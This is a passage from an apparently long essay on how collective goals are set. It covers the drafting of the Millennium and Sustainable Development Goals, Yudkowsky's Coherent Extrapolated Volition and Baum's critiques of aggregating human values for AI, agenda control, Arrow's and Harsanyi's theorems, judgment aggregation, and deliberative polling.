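UN officials settled the remaining disputes over the summer by dividing the commitments between two paragraphs of the declaration. They put those that would go into the plan of action in paragraph 19 and others, including gender equality and decent work for young people, in paragraph 20, where they would count as agreed but not as priorities. All 189 countries approved the declaration on 8 September 2000.

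The UN and the donors now had different lists. At a World Bank meeting in Washington in March 2001, officials from the big agencies argued about which to keep. The audience of more than 200 included delegates from just over a dozen developing countries. A task force from the UN, the OECD, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund then merged the lists, and Annan published the result that September in a four-page annex. Mark Malloch Brown, who headed the UN's development agency, later recalled that he and a small group wrote up the goals in a basement of the UN's New York office. They were so casual about it that they almost forgot the environment, according to CIVICUS's *Mark Malloch-Brown*.

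People still disagree about how much these officials decided. Brookings' *The Declaration of the Millennium Development Goals* stresses that they took all the original targets directly from the declaration, and that a team under Michael Doyle, an assistant secretary-general, sorted 18 of its commitments under eight goals. Hulme thinks the donors' list became the basis for the goals, and that "technical" discussions concealed political bargaining. The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, because officials who take every sentence from an agreed text still have a lot of power if they choose which sentences become goals.

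The deadlines in the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) are the clearest sign of who had influence over them. Goals 1 to 7, which mostly concerned conditions in poor countries, had deadlines. Goal 8 covered what rich countries should do about aid, trade and debt, and none of its targets had a deadline. Hulme and Scott, in *The Political Economy of the MDGs*, call the goals primarily a product of the rich world.

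But the officials also restored some of what governments had set aside. They made gender equality a separate goal again and quietly added contraceptive use as an indicator of progress against HIV. Hulme observes that gender equality and reproductive health fared better when international officials drafted the goals than when the General Assembly did. The Assembly was more inclusive, but it protected women's health less because it gave a few hostile governments more power to block proposals.

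Leaving the final list to officials also left it open to challenge. In 2005 the US ambassador to the UN, John Bolton, supported the declaration's goals but dismissed the MDGs as a product of UN staff that member states had never ratified.

Governments kept much tighter control of the successor list, the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). Colombia's government began promoting the idea in 2011, according to the foreword to a book by Caballero, a Colombian diplomat. Negotiators at the 2012 Rio+20 summit agreed in the early hours of the morning to develop the goals, in what Impakter describes as an atmosphere of distrust and bickering.

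The General Assembly then set up an Open Working Group with 30 seats: seven each for Africa and for Asia and the Pacific, six for Latin America and the Caribbean, and five each for Eastern Europe and for the Western group. So many countries wanted to join that 70 of them shared the seats. India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka shared one, and Iran, Japan and Nepal shared another. This broke up the usual blocs, since countries that shared a seat often belonged to different ones. Other governments could attend and speak.

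The group met 13 times between March 2013 and July 2014. Even here two people, the ambassadors of Kenya and Hungary, wrote the successive drafts as co-chairs, but they had to revise them in front of everyone. The group proposed 17 goals with 169 targets. All UN members then negotiated for most of 2015, changed the wording of some targets and kept every goal. The General Assembly adopted the package by consensus on 25 September 2015.

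Ordinary people had more chance to comment on the SDGs than on the MDGs. In essays hosted by ODI (2013), a London think tank, Helen Clark of the UN's development agency reported that more than a million people had already taken part in consultations. Justine Greening, Britain's development minister, said the MDGs had not tackled problems such as violence, poor governance and the lack of a political voice. The SDGs include a goal on peace and justice and a target on reproductive health. They apply to rich countries as well as poor ones, which the development economist Richard Jolly called "a major advance" in an interview with UN News (2015).

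The SDGs still omit sexual orientation, a subject many governments would have refused to include, and the climate goal leaves the main decisions to the separate UN climate talks. The negotiators also avoided ranking the goals, which made agreement easier but lets each government decide which of the 169 targets to take seriously.

It is hard to tell whether either list made much difference. Brookings' *Own the Goals* credits the MDGs with helping to raise tens of billions of dollars for things like HIV drugs and mosquito nets. *Lessons from the Making of the MDGs* (Hulme, 2010) argues that they had only a limited impact on policies. John McArthur and Krista Rasmussen estimated in *Change of Pace* (2018) that at least 21 million more people were alive by 2015 than if earlier trends in death rates had continued, but new medicines and economic growth could explain part of that difference.

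Being left out of the MDGs seems to have mattered too. *The Power of Numbers* (2014), a set of case studies led by Sakiko Fukuda-Parr, Alicia Ely Yamin and Joshua Greenstein, found that the goals drew attention away from important matters they omitted, including broader work on reproductive health. Frank Biermann and colleagues' review of more than 3,000 studies, *Scientific Evidence on the Political Impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (2022), found that the SDGs had changed how governments and organisations talk, but had rarely changed laws, budgets or institutions.

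Even with wider participation, a country could still withdraw its support later. The United States joined the consensus on the SDGs in 2015, then told the General Assembly in March 2025 that it rejected them.

### Asking an AI what humanity wants

Some AI researchers have hoped to do without a drafting committee. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, proposed that a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world should pursue humanity's combined wishes. He meant what people would choose if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they hope to be, and had developed further together, rather than the wishes they express now.

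In his example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so handing him box A would do what he asked without giving him what he wants. The AI would reason this way about everybody on Earth, predicting how their views would change as they learned, reflected and talked to each other. It would then act where the predictions agreed. It would give less weight to a wish that was hard to predict, that contradicted the person's other wishes, or that the person would not understand today.

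In Yudkowsky's scheme, a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so it would not be a majority vote. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. This rule is cautious and has some of the appeal of consensus. But under consensus, a person who objects can stop the decision, whereas this AI would go by the objections it predicts people would have after more thought. If it predicted wrongly, the people affected could not block the decision by objecting.

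In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute objects that humanity has no single combined view for an AI to discover. He argues that designers first have to make three decisions, each of which can change the answer.

Whoever sets the goal must decide who has standing, meaning whose values count. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and leaving out children, future generations or animals could change the result a great deal. They must also decide how to measure what each individual values. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, with estimates ranging from −6% a year to infinity. A negative rate means people value a future benefit more than a present one, and an infinite rate means they don't value it at all. Some of that range reflects what researchers asked about, such as money or health,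 but Baum attributes much of it to how they measured discounting.

Yudkowsky's proposal adds choices about measurement, such as how long the imagined reflection lasts and whether people reflect alone or in groups. Designers must also decide how to aggregate the results, for instance whether to count everyone equally or give strong feelings more weight. They cannot leave these decisions to the AI, because it would need the answers before it could work out what people want. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which in many countries depended on a vote by men.

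*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) later showed that someone who wanted a particular result could exploit each decision. The table gives some of the paper's examples. Gerrymandering means drawing the boundaries of electoral districts to favour one side.

| Decision | How designers could tilt it | How others could tilt it later |
|---|---|---|
| Standing: whose values count | Include only their allies | Kill rivals, or stop them from taking part |
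| Measurement: how to find out what each individual values | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to assimilate |
| Aggregation: how to combine the answers | Group people as in a gerrymander | No separate example, because Baum classes tampering with the count as a change of design |

The designers could draw up a list of defensible rules, work out which one favours them and then defend that rule on principle. Outsiders would find this hard to detect. Past violence can also bias a system, even if its designers are honest. Baum points out that an AI that counts everyone alive today equally gives less weight to the values of Indigenous peoples than it would have if others had not killed so many of them.

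Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection. He concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," but replies that the programmers would choose only a starting procedure, which humanity's combined wishes could replace with something better. He advises them to follow rules they would want their worst enemies to follow if those enemies were building the AI. They should not adjust the running system to get a result they like, although they may switch it off before the final decision. If the first design turns out badly, they may try perhaps two others.

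The three-faction example can test this reply. Suppose an AI knows what all six options are worth to each of the hundred people, and its designers belong to no faction. If they tell it to choose the option with the highest average, it picks B. If they doubt that anyone can compare the strength of different people's feelings, and instead tell it to choose whatever a majority prefers to each alternative, it picks X1. If they leave out the second faction, perhaps because its members are under 18, C has the highest average among the remaining 70 people, at 81.9, ahead of X1 at 78.6 and B at 75.7. C also has the highest average among all hundred people if nobody has thought of B.

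So the designers could reach three different outcomes without changing anyone's preferences, and could offer a respectable reason for each. If they can predict the results, choosing the procedure amounts to choosing the outcome. Even Yudkowsky's limit of three attempts would be enough to get any of the three. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI in general, arguing that combining people's views cannot replace moral judgement and "merely relocates it", often to where it is hard to see.

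The reply is stronger when designers cannot foresee the result, as when a court draws a jury by lot. Trying several defensible procedures and seeing where they agree also helps. In the example, B has the highest average and is also best for whichever faction does worst, and together these results support B better than either does alone. X1 wins only if the designers ignore how strongly people feel. Yudkowsky would add that people's preferences might move closer together as they thought further, but the designers would still have to decide how much further, and nobody could check whether the designers had correctly predicted what people would come to think.

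He also accepts that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent bloc, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20% under his procedure. He declines to build in a bill of rights because he does not trust himself to write the right one and thinks that imposing it would amount to taking over the world. This leaves the 20% without the veto they would have under consensus. Seth Baum suggests limiting what the combined values can decide and using a fixed ethical standard for the rest. This could protect the minority, but someone would have to choose the standard.

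### Sharing the power to propose

The obvious remedy is to let everyone make proposals. This helps a good deal by making the alternatives visible, but the decision rule still determines who wins. In the example, the second faction would put B forward alongside C. A straight majority vote would select C, because all 55 members of the first faction prefer it. Under consensus, either side could block the other's proposal, and the outcome would depend on which side could live with Q longer.

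Switzerland shows how open proposals can work on a large scale. Any 100,000 voters can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment, and parliament can put a counter-proposal on the same ballot. Voters may approve both and say which they prefer if both pass, so nobody has to accept a poor proposal to escape the status quo. But collecting signatures takes money and organisation. Lupia (1992) examined when such votes serve the majority and when they serve a well-organised minority that controls the agenda. Credible endorsements can help voters, who often don't know what the people behind a proposal want.

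Another remedy is to choose the proposer by lot. Suppose the group allows only the six options. If it draws one of the hundred people at random, C has a 55% chance and B has a 45% chance, since B is also the best option the third faction can get everyone to accept. If it draws a faction instead, the chance of B rises to two thirds, and the second faction's expected value is about 58, up from 35 when the first faction always proposes. But if members can invent new options, the second faction may write its own version of C, and the lottery will only decide who gets to exploit the others.

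Drawing a new proposer at random after each refusal removes much of the proposer's advantage. David Baron and John Ferejohn analysed this method in *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989), mostly under majority rule, but their reasoning also works when everyone must agree. Suppose three equally placed members are dividing 100, and each refusal shrinks the total by 10%. A member who refuses can expect a third of the remaining 90, which is 30. The proposer therefore has to offer each of the others 30 and keeps 40. With a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the proposer could have kept almost everything. If each refusal destroyed 70% of the total, the others would accept 10 each and the proposer would keep 80, so the method works best when nobody urgently needs a deal.

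Rotation has similar advantages, but only if the person whose turn it is writes the proposals. The presidency of the UN Security Council changes every month, but France, Britain and the United States draft most of its resolutions on particular countries, under an informal practice known as penholding.

Goals can also expire, so that the people who set them do not control the agenda forever. Romer and Rosenthal warned that expiry may backfire, using the example of American proposals to review government programmes from a base of zero every five years. An agency that controls its own budget proposal could gain from such a rule, because legislators would have to accept its terms or see the programme disappear.

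The three factions would face the same problem. Suppose they have adopted B, and it lapses to Q after ten years. A proposer from the first faction can then offer C, and everyone will accept it. If B instead remains in force until the members agree on a replacement, the second faction will block C. This rule seems better when the group starts with B, but it would also protect C if the group had started there, because the first faction would refuse to give up C for B. A group could reduce both dangers by letting agreements expire and letting the members who gained least from the old one propose first.

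The SDGs run until 2030, and governments have agreed to discuss what comes next at a summit in September 2027. Unless they first agree to keep the current goals until they adopt new ones, whoever drafts the next list will be giving them a choice between that list and no goals at all.

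## Why individual preferences do not add up to one collective goal

Even if nobody controlled the agenda at the 2027 summit and every government honestly ranked every possible goal, those rankings might not produce a collective one. More patient negotiation would not remove the difficulty, because it comes from the arithmetic of combining rankings. Social choice theorists have worked out quite precisely when it arises and what a group has to give up to avoid it.

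Combining individual preferences is straightforward when there are only two options. Kenneth May, an American mathematician, proved in 1952 that only majority rule gives all voters equal influence, treats both options alike and breaks a tie as soon as one voter switches sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that a supermajority rule with a default option doesn't treat the two alike. Consensus favors the default most. But majority rule can fail once there is a third option.

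### Majorities that go round in a circle

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe want to decide which of three goals their group should put first, and they rank the goals as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Health | Climate | Schools |
| Ben | Climate | Schools | Health |
| Chloe | Schools | Health | Climate |

Ana and Chloe prefer health to climate, Ana and Ben prefer climate to schools, and Ben and Chloe prefer schools to health. Each person has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, as in the example of a world split over emissions cuts. Whichever goal the group adopts, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative. The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

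The group could vote on two goals at a time, but then the order of the votes decides the winner, and a chair whose only power is to choose the order could get any of the three. If the group first votes between health and climate, and then between the winner and schools, schools wins. If it starts with climate and schools, health wins, and if it starts with schools and health, climate wins.

If each person in Condorcet's cycle stood for a third of humanity, two thirds of the world would support each of its three steps. A person with a consistent ranking can support at most two of those steps, so the three majorities cannot all exceed two thirds. Requiring more than two thirds would therefore prevent a cycle among three options, but larger majorities can still form cycles when there are more options. With four options, a person can support three of the four steps, so majorities of three quarters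 can contradict each other. With ten options, even majorities of 90% can contradict each other.

A rule that ranks one option above another only when everyone prefers it can never produce a cycle, however many options there are. If everyone prefers health to climate and climate to schools, then everyone prefers health to schools. This is an advantage of unanimity, but it comes with a serious drawback.

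Majority cycles may be rare in practice. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each picked a ranking at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%, would produce a cycle. The share grows with the number of voters and options, but even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much less likely, according to a later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. The three-faction example has no majority cycle, but only because the first faction has 55 of the hundred votes, which makes its ranking the majority's ranking.

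### Arrow's theorem

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings would do better. He looked for a method that turns everybody's rankings into one ranking for the group and meets five conditions:

1. The method works for any rankings that people might have.
2. It always produces a consistent ranking of all the options, which may contain ties but no cycles or gaps.
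3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
5. Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose every preference becomes the group's preference, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting fails only the second.

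D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, gives a short proof that builds on the majority cycle. For simplicity, we assume that nobody is indifferent between two options. The fourth condition requires the method to settle each pair based only on who prefers which option. D'Antoni shows that a coalition that wins on one pair must then win on every pair, and that whenever people disagree, exactly one side wins. Any method that meets the first four conditions therefore amounts to a list of winning coalitions.

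By the third condition, everyone together is a winning coalition. A winning coalition with no smaller winning coalition inside it can't be the whole population, because if the population splits in two, one side wins, and that side is smaller than the whole.

Suppose this coalition has at least two members, and we divide it into Reds and Blues and call everyone outside it the Greens. The Reds and Blues win together, but neither group can win alone, so the Greens win whenever they join either one. Any two of the three groups can therefore defeat the third. If every Red ranks the goals as Ana does, every Green as Ben does and every Blue as Chloe does, the result is Condorcet's cycle, which the second condition forbids.

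So the smallest winning coalition must be a single person. If a coalition without that person could also win, other rankings would again produce a cycle. That person therefore wins every dispute and is a dictator.

With three people, D'Antoni can check every case. The conditions leave eight candidates out of more than 10¹⁶⁸ conceivable methods. Three are dictatorships, and the other five, including majority rule, each produce a cycle for some set of rankings. *Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet’s Paradox* (2025) extends the argument to people who are indifferent between some options.

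The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem as proof that there is no coherent will of the people. The economist Amartya Sen concluded instead that rankings contain too little information to support good collective choices. Most social choice theorists now share Sen's more hopeful outlook and study what a group gains and loses by dropping one of the theorem's conditions.

### What it costs to escape

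The first condition is easiest to drop when people's preferences fit on a single line, the pattern that List and Koenig-Archibugi look for on global issues. In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black showed that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting on such preferences produces no cycles and picks the middle voter's favourite. Discussion may help people to see an issue this way. But Black's guarantee doesn't cover preferences that don't fit on a line, such as those of Ana, Ben and Chloe. Their preferences don't fit because the goal in the middle of the line could not be anybody's last choice, and each of their three goals is somebody's last choice.

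Critics of the fourth condition want to use more of the information in people's rankings. The Borda count does this by giving an option one point on each ballot for every place it ranks above last. The table applies this method to the three-faction example with different ballots.

| Options on the ballot | Points for X1 | Points for B | Points for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, B, C | 110 | 90 | 100 | X1 |
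| X1, B, C, Q | 165 | 190 | 200 | C |
| X1, X2, X3, B, Q | 250 | 300 | not listed | B |

Adding the status quo, Q, to the shortest ballot changes the winner from X1 to C, even though all hundred people rank Q below C. So whoever writes the ballot can pick the winner without making any false claim. Voters can also cheat by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last. Borda reportedly answered this criticism by saying that his scheme was for honest people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

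Dropping the third condition, about unanimous preferences, mostly allows absurd methods, such as a ranking fixed in advance regardless of what people want. But Sen found a reason to doubt the condition. He imagined two men, Lewd and Prude, with one copy of a scandalous novel. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it.

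If two men, Prude and Lewd, each decide whether to read a book themselves, the group must rank Lewd reading it above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above Prude reading it. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so the ranking is circular. A group that always follows unanimous preferences therefore can't also guarantee each member a private sphere, unless members stop caring what the others do in theirs.

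Voters could give more information than a ranking by grading each option from terrible to excellent. The group could then rank the options by their middle grade. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed in 2007 that grading can satisfy all five conditions, restated for grades, and Arrow accepted late in life that his framework had left this out. Grading works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good", and it doesn't necessarily protect minorities. If the hundred people use their points as grades, X1 has a middle grade of 100 and B only 80, because the first faction is large enough to determine the middle grade of every option.

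### What remains when everyone has a veto

Arrow's second condition requires ties to carry over. If health ties with climate and climate ties with schools, then health must tie with schools. Even one person's preferences may not meet this condition. Someone who can't taste one extra grain of sugar in their coffee may be indifferent at every step from no sugar to ten spoonfuls, but still prefer one end to the other.

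Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, first written in 1969, requires only the group's strict preferences to be transitive, so that a group that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, but its ties need not follow the same rule. He shows that under Arrow's other conditions there must then be a set of people, the oligarchs, who together decide the group's preferences. The group prefers one option to another whenever all the oligarchs do, and never when any oligarch prefers the opposite. If the oligarchs disagree, the result is a tie. Gibbard calls this a liberum veto oligarchy, after the rule that let a single deputy stop the business of Poland's old parliament.

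When two winning coalitions overlap, the people who belong to both can win on their own. Suppose one coalition can put health above climate against everyone else's opposition, and another can put climate above schools. The group must then rank health above schools, even though the people in both coalitions might be the only ones who prefer health to schools. Repeating this argument leads to one smallest winning coalition, the oligarchs. No coalition can win against the wishes of an oligarch, because its overlap with the remaining oligarchs would then be a winning coalition smaller than the smallest one.

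If the method treats everyone equally, the oligarchs must be the whole population. The group then prefers one option to another only when every member does. This rule is the closest Arrow's framework comes to consensus, and it usually leaves most pairs of options unranked.

The six options in the three-faction example form 15 pairs. Everyone prefers B to Q and C to Q, but people disagree about the other 13 pairs. Treating those pairs as ties is odd, because X1 would then tie with both B and Q, although everyone prefers B to Q. Agreement also becomes less likely as groups grow. If ten people ranked options at random, they would all agree on only one pair in 512 on average. Real people's preferences are more alike than random rankings, but a global body has many more than ten members.

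When members disagree, their combined ranking gives no reason to keep the status quo, because X1, X2 and X3 all tie with Q. The status quo's advantage comes entirely from the procedure. The combined ranking also ranks neither B nor C above the other, so whoever makes the proposals chooses between them.

A group that gives up equal treatment can rank more of its options. If the third faction loses its veto, the number of ranked pairs rises from two to seven. But all five additional pairs put X3 below another option, because the only faction that likes X3 can no longer veto those rankings.

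### Adding up utilities

Sen proved in 1970 that a method that takes into account how strongly each person feels can escape Arrow's result only if it can also compare different people's feelings. John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist, had shown in 1955 what form a collective goal based on such comparisons must take.

Harsanyi measured the strength of people's preferences by the risks they are willing to take. Suppose X1 is worth 100 to a member of the first faction and X3 is worth 0. B is worth 80 to that person if they would be just as happy with B for certain as with an 80% chance of X1 and a 20% chance of X3. Economists call these numbers utilities. A person maximises expected utility if they always choose the gamble with the highest average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

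Harsanyi assumed that every individual maximises expected utility, that society does too, and that society follows any preference or indifference that all its members share. He proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

*W* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

Here *W* is the value of an option to society, *U*₁ is its utility to the first person and *w*₁ is that person's weight. Adding a constant to *W* does not change the ranking.

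A coin toss between X1 and X2 shows why society's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The toss gives each member of the first faction an expected utility of 60, each member of the second 55 and each member of the third 5. Suppose another option gave them exactly these utilities for certain. Everyone would be indifferent between it and the toss, so society would have to be indifferent too. Since society maximises expected utility, this option's value to society must be halfway between those of X1 and X2. The same has to hold for every other gamble, and only a weighted sum meets that requirement.

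Harsanyi avoids Arrow's impossibility result because he starts from utilities and considers only one set of preferences at a time, so he doesn't require a single method that would also work if people's preferences were different.

But his assumptions don't determine the weights. If society must side with any member whose preference nobody opposes, each weight only has to be above zero. The table shows how much this leaves open. It divides the weight the first faction doesn't have between the other two according to their size.

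| First faction's share of the total weight | Best of the five original options | Best option if C is also available |
|---|---|---|
| 55% (everyone counts equally) | B | B |
| 74% | B | C |
| 76% | X1 | C |
| 80% | X1 | X1 |

Among the original five options, X1 overtakes B once the first faction's share of the total weight passes 75%. At that point, each of its members counts about two and a half times as much as anyone outside it. Whoever sets the weights can therefore determine the collective goal while following all of Harsanyi's assumptions.

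Equal weights can also favour the first faction. Choices between gambles show how a person's utilities compare with each other, but they don't fix the length of the scale. The first faction's utilities could run from 0 to 250 instead of from 0 to 100. With equal weights, X1 would then average 140.5 and B 140. Anyone who insists on equal weights therefore also has to decide which people's scales are the same length, and that amounts to comparing people's feelings.

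Harsanyi thought an impartial person should imagine having an equal chance of being anybody, which leads to equal weights. That still leaves the problem of comparing preferences between people. One common solution is to run everyone's scale from their worst option to their best, as the three-faction example does. But then a person who is content with cheap food counts the same as one who is satisfied only by caviar, even if satisfying the second person costs the group far more.

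The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption that society maximises expected utility. Suppose two equally sick patients need the only dose of a medicine. Under that assumption, if both patients count equally, giving the dose to one of them outright is as good as tossing a coin. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both patients a chance. A society that agrees with him has to explain why, after one patient wins the toss, it should hand over the medicine instead of tossing again. It can answer that the loser has already had a fair chance, but then its choice depends on more than who ends up with the medicine.

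### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Governments that negotiate about climate or trade often disagree about what will happen as well as about what they want. When they do, a unanimous decision can be a poor guide to anyone's interests.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor country with a traditional way of life and a rich, fast-changing neighbour across a river. An international organisation will pay for a bridge if the people of the poor country agree. Some of them welcome the bridge because they expect foreign goods and habits to replace the old ways. The rest cherish the old ways and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without changing much. Everyone wants the bridge, but the two groups' reasons are incompatible. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues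 that the organisation should not treat it as a reason to build.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a duel that both men want to fight because each overestimates his chances. Suppose winning is worth 10 to each man, losing is worth −30 and not fighting is worth 0. If each man thinks he has an 80% chance of winning, each expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. But the two together will lose 20 whoever wins. Each man wants the duel only if he thinks his own chance of winning is above 75%, so they can't both want it if they agree on the odds.

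Mongin proved in 1995 that Harsanyi's approach fails when people differ in both beliefs and values. A planner who maximises expected utility and follows every unanimous strict preference must copy either one person's beliefs or one person's values. Under a stronger version of the unanimity condition, no such planner can exist.

One response is to follow a unanimous preference only when people also agree about the relevant probabilities and about which outcomes are better. This removes the contradiction, and the planner no longer has to adopt one person's preferences. Mongin shows that even shared beliefs can mislead. Suppose an urn contains 90 black balls and 10 white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Both balls are white. A planner asks them whether the total number of white balls drawn is odd or even. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so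 both answer that odd is 90% likely. The planner can work out that only someone who drew white would give this answer, so the total must be two, which is even. The two people would have worked this out too if they had heard each other's answers first.

Other economists would follow people's unanimous preferences about outcomes and let the planner supply the probabilities. This would stop the duel, but it would also let the planner's forecast override everyone else's, and somebody has to choose that forecast. Critics, including the philosopher John Broome, doubt that outcomes can be distinguished from gambles clearly enough for this. Every outcome has uncertain consequences of its own, so agreement about outcomes can also hide conflicting beliefs.

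Mongin goes further and objects to relying on unanimity when people agree for conflicting reasons, even if everyone knows exactly what the bridge will do. Suppose the bridge is certain to end the old way of life and make the poor better off. One camp wants only the first effect and the other only the second, but each accepts the effect it dislikes to get the one it wants. Mongin thinks an observer still has no reason to endorse the bridge without first taking sides.

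That seems too strict, since most compromises work this way. The supporters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights also had different reasons for backing it. But unlike two duellists, who cannot both win, a Catholic and an atheist can both get what they hoped for from religious freedom. Mongin also allows that citizens may have the right to decide on the bridge for whatever reasons they like. He objects to outsiders treating their agreement as evidence that the bridge is a good idea.

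### Groups that contradict themselves

A group can also hold inconsistent beliefs even when each member's beliefs are consistent. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe agree that their group should ban deep-sea mining if mining would do serious harm and a ban would work, and not otherwise.

| Member | Would mining do serious harm? | Would a ban work? | Should the group ban mining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
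| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers are inconsistent because the group accepts both reasons for a ban and rejects the ban. In 1986, the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in courts with several judges. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit later generalised it as the discursive dilemma.

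In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They considered methods that accept any consistent set of answers from each member, count all members equally, and settle each question by the same rule, based only on the members' answers to that question. If the questions include two independent claims and whether both are true, no such method always gives the group complete and consistent answers. This matters for the idea of humanity acting as one agent, because List and Koenig-Archibugi require such an agent to have coherent beliefs.

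Most solutions drop the requirement that the group settle each question separately, which List calls propositionwise aggregation in *The theory of judgment aggregation*. The group could vote only on the two reasons and derive the conclusion from them. Ana, Ben and Chloe would then ban mining, although two of them oppose a ban. Or they could vote only on the ban. They would reject it, but they would have no agreed reasons to give the people affected. A chair who knew the members' views could get either result by choosing which questions to put to the vote.

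The group could instead adopt only answers that everyone accepts. Those answers would never contradict each other, but there might be very few. Franz Dietrich and List showed in 2008 that letting a group leave questions unanswered still leads to oligarchy in many such cases, as long as the group accepts whatever follows from its other answers. If all members count equally, each again has a veto. Ana, Ben and Chloe would have no collective answer to any of their three questions, and any mining already under way would continue.

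## Reaching agreement through discussion among very large groups

Arrow's theorem and the results that followed it treat people's preferences as fixed, but Ana, Ben and Chloe might change theirs if they talked before voting. Agreeing on what the choice is about would be enough for a majority vote to give them a clear answer, even if they still wanted different things.

### Agreeing on what the choice is about

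Social choice theorists call a group's preferences single-peaked if they fit on a single line, as Black's guarantee against majority cycles requires. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of power stations. People who discuss them may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, that gas is cleaner but costs more, and that wind is the cleanest and costs the most. Someone who cares most about clean air will then rank wind first, gas second and coal last, and someone who cares most about bills will do the reverse. They still disagree just as much about what to build, but they now place the options on the same line from cheap to clean, which List calls meta-agreement.

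Few large groups will fit one line perfectly, so List and colleagues measure how close a group comes. They find the ordering of the options that fits the most people and record the share it fits. With three options and no ties, that share is always at least two thirds, because an ordering fits everyone except the people who rank its middle option last, and there is always an option that no more than a third of the group ranks last. Ana, Ben and Chloe are exactly at this minimum. With four options the minimum is a third, and with five it is two fifteenths.

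The data came from nine deliberative polls, a method associated with James Fishkin, who co-wrote the paper. Organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing material and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups, put questions to panels of competing experts and policymakers, and then answer the interview questions again. Texan electricity companies commissioned six of the polls. The others dealt with Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, the future of the British monarchy, and two local issues around New Haven, Connecticut. The nine polls covered thirteen issues, which the table groups by how much public attention each had already received.

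| Prior public attention | Number of issues | Share fitting the best line before | Share after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 48.6% | 62.7% | +14.1 |
| Moderate | 3 | 30.8% | 42.4% | +11.6 |
| High | 3 | 75.1% | 74.5% | −0.6 |

The share rose by an average of 10 points across all thirteen issues. The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on sharing property taxes between New Haven and its neighbours. The options there ranged from full local control to compulsory sharing, so they were easy to order along a line. On the three issues that people had already argued about for years, discussion made no difference on average. List and colleagues think this is because everyday argument had already had the same effect. Those three issues also had the fewest options, which raises their starting figures, but the pattern remains after a rough correction for this.

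Participants who knew more by the end moved 15 points closer to arranging the options along a common line, compared with 5 points for the rest. On nine of the thirteen issues, people's first choices were more scattered after the discussion than before, so they had not simply come round to the same opinion.

The evidence is narrower than it looks, because nine of the ten issues with low or moderate attention concerned Texan electricity. All thirteen issues also had an option that no other could beat in a majority vote before discussion began, so the polls did not get any group out of a voting cycle. But they changed which option was unbeaten in eight of the thirteen cases, so the choice of briefing material and experts matters a great deal.

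Agreeing to place the options on a single line also helps consensus much less than it helps majority rule. Suppose governments agree that the question in climate policy is how far to cut emissions, and their preferred cuts range from 20% to 50%. If the existing commitment is 30%, any change is worse for at least one government, so the commitment stays where it is. If it is 10%, every government wants to go further, but one that prefers 20%, and dislikes cutting too much as strongly as cutting too little, will block anything above 30%. Some governments may also think the real question is who should pay for past emissions. They have no natural place on the line, and persuading them to accept it would settle much of the dispute in favour of the others.

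### A hundred people for eight billion

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) discusses Fishkin's trilemma, which is that mass participation, careful discussion and political equality are hard to achieve together. Citizens' assemblies give up mass participation. A lottery picks a small group that resembles the population, and its members discuss the issues on everyone else's behalf.

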